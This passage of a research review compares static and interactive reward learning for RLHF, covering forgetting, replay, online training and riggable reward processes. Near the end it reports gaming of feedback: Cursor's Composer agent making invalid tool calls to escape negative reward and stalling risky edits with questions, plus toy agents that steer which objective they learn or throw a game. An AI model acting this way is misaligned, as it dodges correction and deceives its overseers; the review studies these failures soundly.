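|---|---|---|---|
| Came within 0.5 m of the goal | 65% | 75% | 10% |
| Had to activate collision avoidance | 10% | 40% | 20% |
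| Average distance from the goal | 0.59 m | 1.13 m | 0.61 m |

SURF succeeded in two more runs than FLoRA, but with SURF the robot nearly walked into the person in eight runs, compared with two for FLoRA. Fine-tuning had a much lower success rate than FLoRA but almost the same average distance, so many of its failures were probably narrow.

The other robot, an arm, had to close a real drawer slowly. FLoRA's policy pushed the drawer 2.58 cm on average, SURF's 1.40 cm and fine-tuning's 0.05 cm. FLoRA's policy was also the slowest. No policy closed the drawer, because its spring behaved differently from the simulated one. There were only six runs per method, and a program supplied the preferences for both robots.

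Low-rank training doesn't always prevent forgetting. In tests on language models, *Mitigating Forgetting in Low Rank Adaptation* (2025) found that accuracy on earlier material was 60.9% after ordinary LoRA training. Adding a penalty for moving away from the original model raised this to 65.9%, but the model learned less of the new material or learned it more slowly.

### Forgetting depends on which preferences come next

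In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when a language model learns one preference after another with DPO. They trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on one objective, continued training it on a second, and then tested it on the first. Both stages trained the same LoRA weights, whereas FLoRA would have frozen the weights from the first stage and added a new set for the second.

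DPO has no separate reward model, so the scores here are implicit rewards computed from the policy's probabilities. The margin is the average gap in implicit reward between the preferred and rejected responses, measured relative to the model before any of this training. Accuracy is the share of pairs for which training shifted the gap in favor of the preferred response, so the untrained model scores 50%.

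| Dataset | First objective, then second | Margin on the first | Accuracy on the first |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 0.925 → 0.707 | 67.0% → 61.4% |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.731 → 0.228 | 66.1% → 55.4% |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity, coherence | 4.048 → 3.776 | 86.1% → 80.1% |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence, verbosity | 0.925 → 0.720 | 66.0% → 57.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness, helpfulness | 14.071 → 16.930 | 95.6% → 95.9% |
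| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness, harmlessness | 0.622 → 1.230 | 67.3% → 57.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction-following, honesty | 8.195 → 15.114 | 85.1% → 87.8% |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty, instruction-following | 5.331 → 13.114 | 82.4% → 84.1% |

On HH-RLHF, which Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic, training for helpfulness after harmlessness cut the harmlessness margin by about a quarter, and training in the reverse order cut the helpfulness margin by more than two-thirds. Both losses were partial, since accuracy stayed above 50%. The model fully kept its harmlessness preference on PKU-SafeRLHF, where many of the harmlessness pairs contrast a refusal with a clearly unsafe answer. The two UltraFeedback objectives reward similar answers, so training on either one improved the other.

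On PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled while accuracy fell by almost ten points, so one measure isn't enough. Large gains on some pairs must have hidden losses on others. The losses can also fall on pairs the model seemed to have learned well. When a model was trained on harmlessness after helpfulness on HH-RLHF, the quarter of helpfulness pairs it had ranked most confidently lost the most.

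Training on a new preference can also make a model worse at one it has not yet been trained on. Training for harmlessness alone cut helpfulness accuracy on HH-RLHF to 38.1%, below the untrained model's. Later training for helpfulness raised it to 57.8%.

Bhandari and colleagues ran each order once, with the same settings throughout, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. A separate reward model might forget more or less than these policies did. Still, some new preferences are likely to do more damage than others.

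### Resetting before each update

Hejna and Sadigh (2022), in *Few-Shot Preference Learning for Human-in-the-Loop RL*, start every update from the same weights. They first train a reward model on ten earlier robot tasks, choosing its weights ψ to minimise

$$\sum_i L\bigl(\psi - \alpha\nabla L(\psi, D_i),\, D_i\bigr)$$

where D_i contains the comparisons for task i and L is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The inner expression is what the weights would become after one training step of size α on that task. The method therefore looks for weights that fit each task well after a small update, rather than weights that fit all the tasks at once.

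For a new task, the system asks for comparisons in batches. After each batch, it resets the reward model to ψ and refits it to all the new-task comparisons so far. Errors from overfitting the first few comparisons therefore don't carry over into later updates. In simulated tasks, this method usually matched PEBBLE's performance with a twentieth of the feedback. A version that started from ψ but never reset did worse.

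This keeps what the earlier tasks have in common, such as the value of reaching for an object. It doesn't ensure that the refitted model still ranks behaviour correctly on those tasks, and Hejna and Sadigh's tests only measure success on the new task. For the manager, resetting would prevent damage from building up over many updates, but a single refit on comparisons about length could still damage the scores for accuracy.

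### Replaying old comparisons

Mixing old comparisons into the new training data, known as replay, trains the reward model to keep ranking them correctly. The pooling that worked best for Wolf and colleagues is the most complete form of replay. It takes more compute as the data grows, so developers may prefer to replay a sample of the old comparisons.

*COPR* (2024) tested this on language-model policies that learned to answer questions, summarise Reddit posts and continue film reviews, one after another. Its method replays a few old examples and penalises the policy for moving away from the best policy for each earlier task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average loss on earlier tasks was 0.041 with 1% of the old data replayed, 0.022 with 2%, 0.029 with 5% and 0.019 with 10%. So even a small sample can help, though the benefit didn't grow steadily with its size. With 5% replay, the final score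 on question answering was 0.860, compared with 0.867 for retraining on all the data.

*COPR* also warns that DPO can overfit replayed pairs. DPO's loss always falls when the gap between the preferred and rejected responses widens, so replaying the same few pairs keeps widening that gap. Replay can also slow the learning of a changed preference. In recommender systems, *RAIE* (2026) found that adding replay to LoRA recovered much of what the model had forgotten about users' past preferences, but gains on their later behaviour remained limited.

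A policy may get worse at an old task even if the reward model still recognizes success on it. Nijjer (2026), in *The World Model Remembers, the Actor Forgets*, trained an agent on four small grid tasks in turn while it replayed all its past experience. The agent learned to predict its environment, including the rewards, and trained its policy on experience simulated from those predictions. In three runs, the reward predictor had 99%, 106% and 101% of its original ability to distinguish success from other steps on the task the agent always forgot. But the policy's returns on that task were 0.35, 0.51 and 0.25, all below the pass mark of 0.6.

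More reinforcement learning with the same frozen predictor did not restore the skill in any of the three runs, but training the policy to copy its own best-scoring imagined runs restored it in all three. The rewards came from the environment, not people, and the tasks were tiny, so this may not carry over to large language models. Still, the result is a good reason to test the policy's retention separately from the reward model's.

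### Removing the part of an update that conflicts

*HPSv3++* (2026) uses old data in a different way, to update a reward model that scores generated images. At each step it computes two gradients, g from a batch of new comparisons and h from a batch of old ones. If they point in broadly the same direction, the model takes the new gradient as it is. If their inner product is negative, it removes the conflicting part:

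$$g' = g - \frac{g \cdot h}{h \cdot h}\,h$$

For example, if the new gradient is (3, −1) and the old one is (0, 1), they conflict only in the second weight. The projection gives (3, 0), so the update changes the first weight and leaves the second as it was. A very small step in this direction leaves the loss on the old batch unchanged. A large step can change that loss, and even a small one can change the loss on old comparisons outside the batch.

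Training on about 191,000 new pairs in this way raised the image model's accuracy from 67.2% to 74.7% on judgements of visual quality and from 67.4% to 79.8% on how well images match their prompts. Accuracy on the old test set fell from 77.6% to 76.5%. The paper doesn't report results for ordinary fine-tuning on the same data, so we can't tell how much forgetting the projection prevented. The projection also needs old data at every step, here from a set of 285,000 pairs, and a developer who has that data could replay it instead.

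Bhandari and colleagues' measurements give another reason for doubt. The average cosine between their new and old gradients ranged from −0.007 to 0.028, so the two were almost perpendicular even when the model forgot. At a cosine of −0.007, the component that projection removes would be only 0.7% of the gradient's length. Small conflicts can add up over hundreds of steps, and the measurements cover only LoRA weights and a fixed batch of old data. But they suggest that removing only direct conflicts could fail to prevent much of the forgetting.

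### When the old preferences should go

The experiments on robots and language models treat the old preferences as correct, so retaining more of them always counts as success. In practice, a reward model may need updating because some of its old preferences are wrong. Suppose a robot's original reward model gives too much credit for carrying a cup over a laptop. Under FLoRA, new comparisons about speed may leave that error untouched, and measuring retention by EPIC distance from the original reward would count keeping the error as success. Replaying the comparisons that produced Ziegler and colleagues' "smart copiers" would teach a reward model to favour copying again.

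Resetting restores the original errors before every update, so the new comparisons have to correct them each time. Hejna and Sadigh saw a mild version of this problem when people taught a robot to close a door. Their pre-trained reward model encouraged the robot to grasp the handle first, although it could have just pushed the door with its arm. They suggest that this is why PEBBLE, which did not have this bias, made real progress on that task but not on closing a window. They also expect training from scratch to work better when a new task is very different from the earlier ones.

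Projection can block a change of objective completely. If the manager's reward model has only one weight, on length, her old comparisons push it up and her new ones push it down. The two gradients are opposite, so projection reduces the new one to zero and the model never learns that she wants short summaries. A large network has other directions to move in, but projection would still remove the most direct one. *Continual Low-Rank Adapters for LLM-based Generative Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly argues that the case for keeping frozen LoRA additions from earlier periods weakens when users' preferences change.

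It therefore makes more sense to choose which comparisons to protect than to protect the whole model. If the manager has changed her mind about length, the system can drop her old comparisons about length and keep replaying those about accuracy. (Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's selective forgetting has a similar aim, but it changes only which answers the system explores.)

Sorting the comparisons is hard because one choice can reflect several preferences. If the manager once chose a long, accurate summary over a short, inaccurate one, dropping the pair loses evidence about accuracy, but keeping it preserves the old preference for length. If she judged the same pair again and still chose the long summary, that wouldn't show whether she had stopped caring about length or just cared more about accuracy. Having her compare two summaries of the same length that differ in accuracy would test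 her preference for accuracy separately.

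## Interactive and static reward learning compared

A frozen reward model can't forget old preferences, needs no replay, and needs to be validated only once. Updating it during training is worth the extra work only if the resulting policy is better. Experiments that seem to show a better policy often change several things at once, so the improvement may not come from the updates.

Suppose one team fits the manager's reward model to 1,000 comparisons and freezes it. Another team starts with the same 1,000 and collects 500 more while the policy trains. If the second team's assistant writes better summaries, the extra 500 comparisons alone may explain the difference, so a fair test requires both teams to use the same number of comparisons.

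The two teams should also get equally noisy answers. If the manager picks the summary she really prefers in 73% of comparisons, it takes more than six times as many answers to identify her preference as it would if she picked it in 90%. Noise can put the interactive team at a disadvantage, because a well-trained policy tends to write pairs of good summaries that are hard to tell apart.

The interactive team also uses more computing power, which the static team could have used for a larger reward model. If the manager changes her mind during the experiment, both systems should face the same change at the same time. The static team should still be allowed to retrain on its usual schedule, as a real developer would.

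### Three possible advantages

An interactive learner can select its queries. If the feedback so far makes it clear that the manager values accuracy but leaves her preference about length uncertain, the learner can query her about length.

It can also ask about what the policy does now. *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods* (2026) defines the two kinds of learning by the source of the responses A that people compare:

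$$\text{static: } A_s \sim \pi_0(\cdot \mid x_s) \qquad \text{interactive: } A_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x_t)$$

With static learning, every response comes from the starting policy π₀, so the fitted reward model has no effect on what people see. With interactive learning, each fit changes the policy π_t and therefore the next comparison.

The remaining advantage is the ability to follow a change in the objective, which no amount of old data can give a frozen model.

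Each advantage addresses a different cause of error. Better questions help when the reward model is wrong, data from the current policy helps when the policy produces unfamiliar behaviour, and continued feedback helps when the objective changes. An experiment on one advantage therefore provides little evidence about the other two.

### Early evidence from robots and Atari games

In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind normally collected comparisons throughout training, but in one variant they collected them all at the beginning. In both versions, a program that knew the true score provided the same number of labels, 700 for simulated robots and 5,500 for Atari games.

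Asking people for all their comparisons at the start of training worked poorly. In Pong, it sometimes produced a policy that avoided losing points but didn't try to win any, so the same rally went on endlessly. The reward model had captured only part of the true reward, probably because early clips of a weak player show many lost points and few won ones. If people had also been asked later in training, they could have compared an endless rally with a winning shot.

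Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) tested a frozen reward model under more favorable conditions in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained a policy and reward model together on nine games, using up to 6,800 labels and some expert demonstrations. Then they froze the reward model from the most successful run and trained a new policy on it from scratch. The new policy had a finished reward model from its first step, which should have made learning easier.

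Training new policies on a fixed reward model never did significantly better than the original training, and it did much worse in Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. The new policies exploited errors in the reward model, so the predicted reward rose while the game score collapsed. Policies trained alongside their reward models sometimes exploited errors too, especially when labels were noisy, but only temporarily, because new labels penalised the exploit once it became common.

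Both experiments favour collecting labels on the current policy's behaviour, but neither supports using a special rule to choose which clips people label. In the 2017 project, choosing clips on which several reward models' predictions differed did worse on some tasks than picking clips at random. Ibarz and colleagues found no improvement from a similar rule and went back to random selection.

### Better data and practice on the policy's own text

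Bai and colleagues found that crowdworkers clearly preferred the interactively trained language models to the earlier static ones. But the newer models had about 20% more data and better training settings, so the researchers ran a controlled test with two 52-billion-parameter policies.

An experiment compared two policies trained with the same settings except for their reward models' data. One reward model learned from about 44,000 comparisons, mostly of responses from early models. The other learned from the same number, split evenly among those early comparisons, comparisons of responses that an earlier reward model had picked as the best of several, and comparisons of responses from policies already trained with RLHF. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy whose reward model learned from the mixed data.

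Both reward models were frozen before policy training began, so the test measures the value of comparing better responses, not the value of updating the models during training. A third of the mixture came from picking the best of several responses, which doesn't require interaction with a newly trained policy. The better responses were also harder to judge. The team's final reward model predicted people's choices with 74% accuracy on the early data and 67% on data from the RLHF policies.

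*Understanding the performance gap between online and offline alignment algorithms* (Tang, Guo and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2024) compared offline policies, which learn from a fixed set of responses, with online policies, which learn from their own. For each of four tasks, an 11-billion-parameter gold preference model labelled a fixed set of response pairs. The offline policies trained directly on those pairs, using a method related to DPO. For the online policies, the team trained a smaller preference model on the same pairs and froze it. The online policies then generated new responses, and the frozen model chose between them.

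The online policies generally won more often than the offline policies at the same KL divergence from the starting policy, according to the gold model, and their best results were better on all four tasks. The offline policies had the advantage of a search over many settings, while the online policies used only one. However, the comparison did not equalize compute, and the online method needs more.

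In a follow-up test, an offline policy trained on a shuffled copy of all the data an online policy had trained on. Although the pairs were the same, this closed little of the gap between the two on three of the four tasks. Shuffling the data only slightly did no harm. The pairs therefore seem to help most when they roughly match what the policy is currently writing. Pairs written by a fully trained online policy didn't help an offline policy much either, despite their higher quality.

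Researchers call this "online" learning, but the reward model never changes and nobody gives new feedback. The result shows that a policy learns better by training on text it generates itself, even with static reward learning. It doesn't show how much updating the reward model would add. Updating might help, because the frozen preference model became less accurate as the policy's text became less like the original pairs.

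*Humanline* (2025) describes a similar pattern in other studies. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning method that usually trains on fresh responses, does about as well as DPO when both use static data. Giving DPO fresh responses closes much, but not all, of its gap with ordinary PPO. *Humanline* also notes that online training takes more time and computing and is less stable.

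### How many labels interaction can save

Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) update the reward model in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. They compared four ways of training a 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, with a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro standing in for people.

| Version | Responses that get compared | Updates |
|---|---|---|
| Offline | From the starting policy | Once, after all the labels |
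| Periodic | From the latest retrained policy | From scratch every 25,600 labels |
| Online | From the current policy, picked at random | Every 64 labels |
| Information-directed | From the current policy, picked using the reward model's uncertainty | Every 64 labels |

The information-directed version needed fewer than 20,000 labels to match the offline version with 200,000. The periodic version would not yet have retrained at 20,000 labels, so it would still be identical to the offline one. Much of the benefit may therefore depend on updating far more often than the weekly rounds that Bai and colleagues used.

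The four versions come close to separating current-policy data from better-chosen questions, but they differ in other ways as well. The online version writes 16 responses to each prompt and trains the policy on the best and worst of them, so part of the saving in labels comes from extra computing. It also uses a different training signal. If the reward model gives response Y a probability p of beating Y′, the policy adjusts the probability of writing Y in proportion to

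$$p - \tfrac{1}{2} + \varepsilon$$

where ε is a small positive number. With p at 0.6 and no ε, the policy raises one response by 0.1 and lowers the other by 0.1. With ε at 0.02, the figures become 0.12 and 0.08, so on balance the policy favours text it already writes. Without this nudge, online training eventually collapsed unless the team lowered the learning rate or went back to an earlier version of the policy. One plausible reason is that lowering a response's probability moves some of it to text that nobody has rated.

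Asghari and colleagues also predict that a million labels would match a billion offline ones. This prediction extrapolates the offline curve to 5,000 times the size of the largest dataset in the experiment, so it is much weaker evidence than the tenfold saving they measured. The simulated preferences never changed, so the experiment doesn't test whether frequent updates help a system keep up with a user's changing preferences.

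*Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026) points out that data from the current policy exposes ranking errors that fixed comparisons can miss, but can't teach behaviour that the policy rarely produces.

Mixing fixed data with newly generated responses is an obvious remedy. In *Alignment through Meta-Weighted Online Sampling* (2025), online and mixed methods clearly beat purely offline ones, but the quality and variety of the models' own responses often limited them. The paper's method keeps the fixed data and generates new responses only where it predicts they will help. It outperformed the other methods and took 53% less time than online DPO.

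### A fourfold gain from learning anything at all

Personalisation seems like the best case for interaction, because nobody has data about a new user in advance. *PREFER*, the system that personalises summaries of product reviews, represents a user by weights on ten aspects of a product. It selects review sentences that match those weights, receives a rating of the summary, and adjusts the weights. With stable preferences, it scored 0.398 over the last 20 of 100 rounds, compared with 0.101 for a static version. The score is

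$$\tilde{U} = \frac{w \cdot z - 1/K}{1 - 1/K}$$

where w is the user's true weights, z is the mix of aspects in the chosen sentences, and K is 10. Choosing sentences spread evenly over all the aspects scores 0.

The static version never learned from the user's ratings. By default, both versions start by assuming that the user cares equally about every aspect, and the static one keeps that assumption for all 100 rounds. The fourfold gap therefore measures the benefit of learning from 100 ratings compared with learning from none. A static reward model in the usual sense would learn from an initial set of ratings, such as the first 50, and then stop.

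In another experiment, *PREFER* learned from ten simulated users for 100 rounds and then froze their profiles. On 50 new products, the chosen sentences had a cosine similarity of 0.742 with the users' true weights, compared with 0.513 for a profile that weighted everything equally. So a frozen profile can work well while preferences are stable.

In another experiment, both versions started from a profile based on half of one user's past reviews, and the other half determined the ratings. Continuing to learn raised the usefulness of the chosen sentences by only 0.003. There was little left to learn because the starting profile already had a cosine similarity of 0.98 with the target. The gain was 0.004 when the ratings came from a separately built set of aspects. It rose to 0.024 when GPT-5-mini played the user, though the 95% interval for that gain ran from 0.003 to 0.052.

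Feedback also helps only if the system can use it. When choosing review sentences, Gemma-3-4B averaged 0.474 with its recent ratings in the prompt and 0.468 without them. When it started with information about the user's history, the ratings made almost no difference (0.461 and 0.463).

The drift test simulated a user who gradually lost interest in one aspect and gained interest in another. It compared two versions that both kept learning, one that always picked the highest-scoring sentences and one that added some randomness. The version with randomness recovered better, probably because it kept showing the user sentences about aspects it had rated low. This is evidence that exploration helps while preferences change, but the test had no static version, so it doesn't measure how much worse a frozen profile would have done.

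### When the person stops giving feedback

Constant supervision takes a lot of people's time, so a system may have to continue without it. *Pref-GUIDE* (Ji and Chen, 2025) used recordings of 50 people who each rated a learning agent continuously for five or ten minutes. A reward model trained on those ratings then took over for another 15 or 50 minutes. The tasks were bowling, finding a treasure, and hide and seek.

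People seemed to change how they rated an agent, rewarding it early on for exploring and later expecting it to head for the goal. Ji and Chen therefore compare ratings only within five-second windows. Each window contains ten ratings, which make 45 pairs, and pairs with nearly equal ratings count as ties. If someone's ratings get stricter over ten minutes, the order within each window should still be right.

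A person can start rating more strictly without changing their objective. They may have wanted the treasure all along and become harder to impress. The evidence that the objective changed is also indirect. Similar behaviour got different ratings at different times, which careless rating could also cause.

With ratings from the 15 people who did best on cognitive tests, the reward models trained on pairs led to better policies than models that predicted the ratings directly. With ratings from all 50 people, the models trained on pairs did slightly worse than the direct ones on the treasure task. Letting all 50 reward models vote on each pair worked best, and on two tasks it beat expert-designed rewards. Voting uses feedback from 50 people, while each individual model uses feedback from one, but voting also beat a single model trained on everyone's data in two of the three tasks.

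Policies kept improving with these frozen reward models after the people had left, unlike in the early-questions version of Pong. One difference is that the agents also received occasional rewards from the game itself, which could have limited the damage from errors. The study shows that a short interactive phase can be enough to make progress. Ji and Chen did not test continued feedback, so the study can't show what another 50 minutes of it would have added.

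### Which advantage each study tests

| Comparison | Labels | Advantage it tests |
|---|---|---|
| *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*: questions throughout or only at the start | Equal | Data from the current policy |
| Ibarz and colleagues: updated or frozen reward model | Frozen model starts with all of them | Data from the current policy |
| Bai and colleagues: mixed or early data | Equal | Data from better policies |
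| Tang and colleagues: own or fixed responses | Equal, with none added | Practice on the policy's own text |
| Asghari and colleagues: four schedules | Performance measured at each number | Data from the current policy and better questions |
| *PREFER*, stable preferences | 100 or none | None separately |
| *PREFER*, drift | Equal, no static version | Exploration during a change |
| Ji and Chen: reward models after people leave | Equal, except for voting | None |

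The evidence is by far the strongest for using data from the current policy, and it is mixed for better-chosen questions. Unlike these studies, Gangadharaiah and Narayanaswamy's experiment compares an interactive learner with a static one after the objective changes. Their frozen model did no better than random choice once half the users' ratings had flipped. One would expect that result, and a comparison with a static model retrained every month would be more useful.

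### Reward models that work for only one policy

McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, argue that a good policy is not enough to show that a reward model is good. They call the policy trained alongside the reward model the sampler. A relearner is a new policy trained from scratch on the finished, frozen reward model. If the reward model represents the task, the relearner should do about as well as the sampler.

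The experiment used a simulated cheetah that has to run, with ten reward models for each setting and five relearners for each model. The number of comparisons was fixed, but the sampler's total training while they were collected varied, up to eight million steps. With more training, the sampler performed better but the relearners performed worse.

This is likely because a well-trained sampler soon runs well, so most of the comparisons show two good runs. A new policy begins by flailing, and the reward model was trained on too few examples of flailing to guide the policy towards running. When the sampler was trained for only one million steps, the comparisons covered poor, middling and good behaviour more evenly.

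In a small grid with two rooms, the agent had to stay in the inner one. The samplers mostly did, so the reward models had little training data from the outer room and sometimes gave parts of it very high rewards by accident. Some relearners went to those parts and earned almost no true reward. Averaging five reward models reduced these errors, and every relearner then did at least as well as its sampler. The samplers' own performance hardly changed, so testing only the samplers would not have revealed the difference. Both environments are simple. In the grid, training the sampler for longer did not make relearning worse.

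The frozen reward models in Ibarz and colleagues' Atari experiments learned from data that followed one policy's progress, and were then used to train another. They may have failed partly because this interactive data was too narrow. A static dataset designed to cover bad, average and good play might have done better.

It also matters to a developer who wants to move the manager's preferences to a new assistant. If the old assistant has long avoided inaccurate summaries, the recent comparisons may contain very few of them, and the reward model may fail to penalise the new assistant for writing them. Keeping the early comparisons helps. Wolf and colleagues' restarted policies were also relearners, and they did best with pooled data, which included text from the original policy.

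Another argument for static learning is its lower cost. *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations* (2019) objects that collecting preferences during training takes thousands of labels and constant human supervision. Tang and colleagues describe offline methods as much simpler and cheaper, though online methods did better in their experiments. Kaufmann and colleagues note that a static dataset also makes it easier for researchers to develop and evaluate methods.

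A frozen reward model is also easier to audit. Reviewers can read the whole dataset, test the model, and know that the developer will use the version they tested. An interactive model that updates every 64 labels goes through more than 300 versions in 20,000 labels, and a problem can appear in any of them.

An audit of a frozen model still covers only the kinds of data in its tests, so the model can pass and then fail on unfamiliar requests. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, trained reward models on labels from a weaker model and tested them on other datasets about the same broad quality, such as helpfulness. One model beat its weaker teacher by 0.33 percentage points on the dataset it was trained on but trailed the teacher by 2.61 points on another, even with a method meant to prevent this.

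### Acting before the reward is known

All of these systems, static or interactive, separate learning the reward from acting on it. Shah and colleagues argued in 2020 that a single policy should do both, an approach called assistance. The assistant treats the person's goals as unknown and can use any action to do useful work, ask a question, or both.

Suppose a kitchen robot doesn't know whether its owner wants soup or stew, and the owner will be home in 10 minutes. Both dishes need 10 minutes of chopping onions and then 20 minutes of cooking. A robot that must learn the reward before it acts will wait, ask, chop and cook, which takes 40 minutes. A robot that can act while uncertain will chop the onions while it waits, then ask and cook, so dinner will be ready in 30 minutes.

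Assistance also changes which questions are worth asking. The value of an answer is the improvement it makes to the best available action:

$$\text{value} = \mathbb{E}_{\text{answer}}\Bigl[\max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a) \mid \text{answer}]\Bigr] - \max_a \mathbb{E}[r(a)]$$

For example, suppose a summary is worth 0.8 to the manager if its length is right and 0.4 if not. If the assistant is 60% sure she wants a short one, writing a short one is worth 0.64 on average, and asking first raises this to 0.8. If it is 95% sure, asking raises the value only from 0.78 to 0.8. If the annoyance of being asked subtracts 0.05, the assistant should ask only in the first case. A system that aims only for an accurate reward model would ask in both cases.

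In principle, assistance can't do worse than learning first and acting later, because an assistant can ask all its questions at the start if that is the best plan. This assumes that the assistant can find the best plan and that its beliefs about the person are right. An assistant that misunderstands what people's actions mean could confidently help with the wrong thing.

Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, showed that the planning is possible in a fairly complex task. A person builds a house in a version of Minecraft, and the assistant can place or break blocks but can't see the plan, which is one of more than 10^400 possibilities. The two share one reward, so a correct block counts the same whoever places it. A correct block adds 1 and a wrong one subtracts 1. If the assistant has a probability p of being right, placing a block adds 2p − 1 on average, so it should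 place the block at 70% certainty and hold back at 40%.

PPO mostly learned to do nothing, because early guesses tend to be wrong and lose points. AssistanceZero instead trains a neural network to predict rewards and the person's next actions, and uses these predictions to search through possible moves. The table shows averages over 1,000 games with a simulated person.

| Assistant | House completed | Person's place and break actions | Share of the house built by the assistant |
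|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | – |
| PPO, best version | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

Real players also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero. They rated it much more helpful than an assistant trained by imitation and nearly as helpful as an expert human. It also responded to corrections. In one game, it built the walls too high, and after the player broke a single block, it removed the rest of the extra height.

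These results support part of Shah and colleagues' argument, since an assistant that is unsure of the goal can still do useful work and learn from what the person does. But they don't compare such an assistant with one that first works out the plan from questions or from watching the player, then builds with that estimate fixed, using no more of the player's time. That is the comparison the argument is about. The PPO assistant played the same assistance game, and the imitation-trained assistant didn't learn a reward model. The plan also stays the same throughout each game, so the assistant had no practice with a player who decides halfway through to build a different house.

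## When the system influences the feedback that corrects it

When a reward model keeps learning, its new data come from people reacting to the system, so the system's behaviour can affect the corrections it gets. Suppose the manager asks for detailed summaries when she is at her desk and short ones when she is on her phone, and the assistant decides when to ask her which she wants. Short summaries are easier to get right, so if training rewards the assistant for ending up with a high score, it does best by asking while she is on her phone. It could have predicted her answer in either case, so asking only gets it an easier objective.

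This can't happen with a frozen reward model, because nothing the policy does can change the ratings that the model learned from.

### Riggable and influenceable learning

Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, describe a learning process as a rule that gives each reward function R a probability P(R | h), where h is the full history of the agent's actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if the history matters only as evidence about the world:

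$$P(R \mid h) = \sum_\mu P(R \mid \mu)\,P(\mu \mid h)$$

Here μ is a possible world, and P(R | μ) doesn't depend on anything the agent does.

A weaker condition is that the agent can't shift the outcome on average. Let e(h) be the average of the reward functions, weighted by their probabilities after a history h. The process is unriggable if, from any point onwards, the expected value of e(h) is the same whatever policy the agent follows, and riggable otherwise.

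In their example, a child asks one parent whether to become a banker or a doctor and treats the answer as final. The child will earn 10 points if the objective is banking, but only 1 if it is medicine.

| What the child believes | Expected objective after asking the mother | After asking the father | Learning process |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents agree, but it could be on either career | Half banking, half medicine | The same | Uninfluenceable |
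| Each parent is equally likely to say either, independently | Half banking, half medicine | The same | Unriggable but influenceable |
| The mother will say banking, the father medicine | Banking | Medicine | Riggable |

When the child knows the parents will disagree, it chooses its objective by choosing which parent to ask. Suppose asking the mother loses the child 1 point under either objective. The child still asks her, because 10 − 1 = 9 is more than the 1 point it would get after asking the father. Yet asking the mother is worse than asking the father by both a banker's and a doctor's standards.

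Unriggable processes can go wrong too. In another example from the paper, a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win. Before the toss, it can swap the objectives so that it is rewarded when the other side wins. Each objective has a 50% chance whether or not the agent swaps, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent swaps.

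The child accepted a result that was certain to be worse under every candidate objective. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an agent's best policy never does this if the process is unriggable. If the process is riggable, there is always some relabelling of the reward functions that preserves weighted averages and makes the best policy accept such a result. A riggable process may therefore cause no trouble with its present objectives.

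They also prove that every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same expected reward function after every history, provided the set of possible worlds is large enough. This result offers limited reassurance because the two processes have the same best policy, so the counterpart of the chess process would also lead the agent to throw the game. For the parents who answer independently, the counterpart uses objectives that neither parent would give, such as 1.5 times banking minus 0.5 times medicine.

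### Pointless questions and avoided answers

Armstrong and colleagues trained agents on a small grid version of the career problem, where money to the north was worth 10 to a banker, a stethoscope to the south was worth 1 to a doctor, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. An agent that asked nobody assigned each objective a 50% probability. The researchers treated the mother's answer as the correct objective. They compared an ordinary agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective was whatever the mother would say if asked.

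| What the parents will say | What the ordinary agent does | Score it expects | Its score under the mother's objective | Counterfactual agent's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother banking, father medicine | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both medicine | Asks nobody and takes the money | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Each equally likely to say either | Asks the father, who is nearer | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |

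The agent that asks neither parent has learned that either one would say medicine. But until it hears the answer, its objective still gives half its weight to banking.

A similar pattern appeared in Composer, Cursor's deployed coding agent, which learned to avoid feedback without changing anyone's mind. According to daily.dev, Cursor retrains Composer on real user interactions and releases a new version every five hours. Cursor used to discard training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a malformed request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so it never received the negative reward. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. Composer also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because part of its reward depended on the edits it made.

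Armstrong and colleagues' remedy is to base the reward on what would have happened without the agent. If an agent must maximise whatever reward someone will write in an envelope an hour from now, it can write its own. If the reward is instead what someone would have written had the agent never been switched on, tampering with the envelope achieves nothing. This construction makes any learning process uninfluenceable. But developers must choose the default behaviour that defines "without the agent", and the agent must work out what people would have said, which is much harder outside a simple grid world.

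The remedy also conflicts with correcting a system while it runs. Armstrong and colleagues accept that a process people can modify at run time "will almost certainly be riggable", and most interactive reward learning lets people do this. But a riggable process causes harm only if the agent can change the feedback and its planning or training rewards it for doing so. Losey and colleagues' robot arm plans each path with its current weights, without accounting for how the path might affect the next push, so it has no incentive to steer the user. Armstrong and colleagues leave open whether an "almost unriggable" process could stay easy to correct.

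### Whose preferences should count

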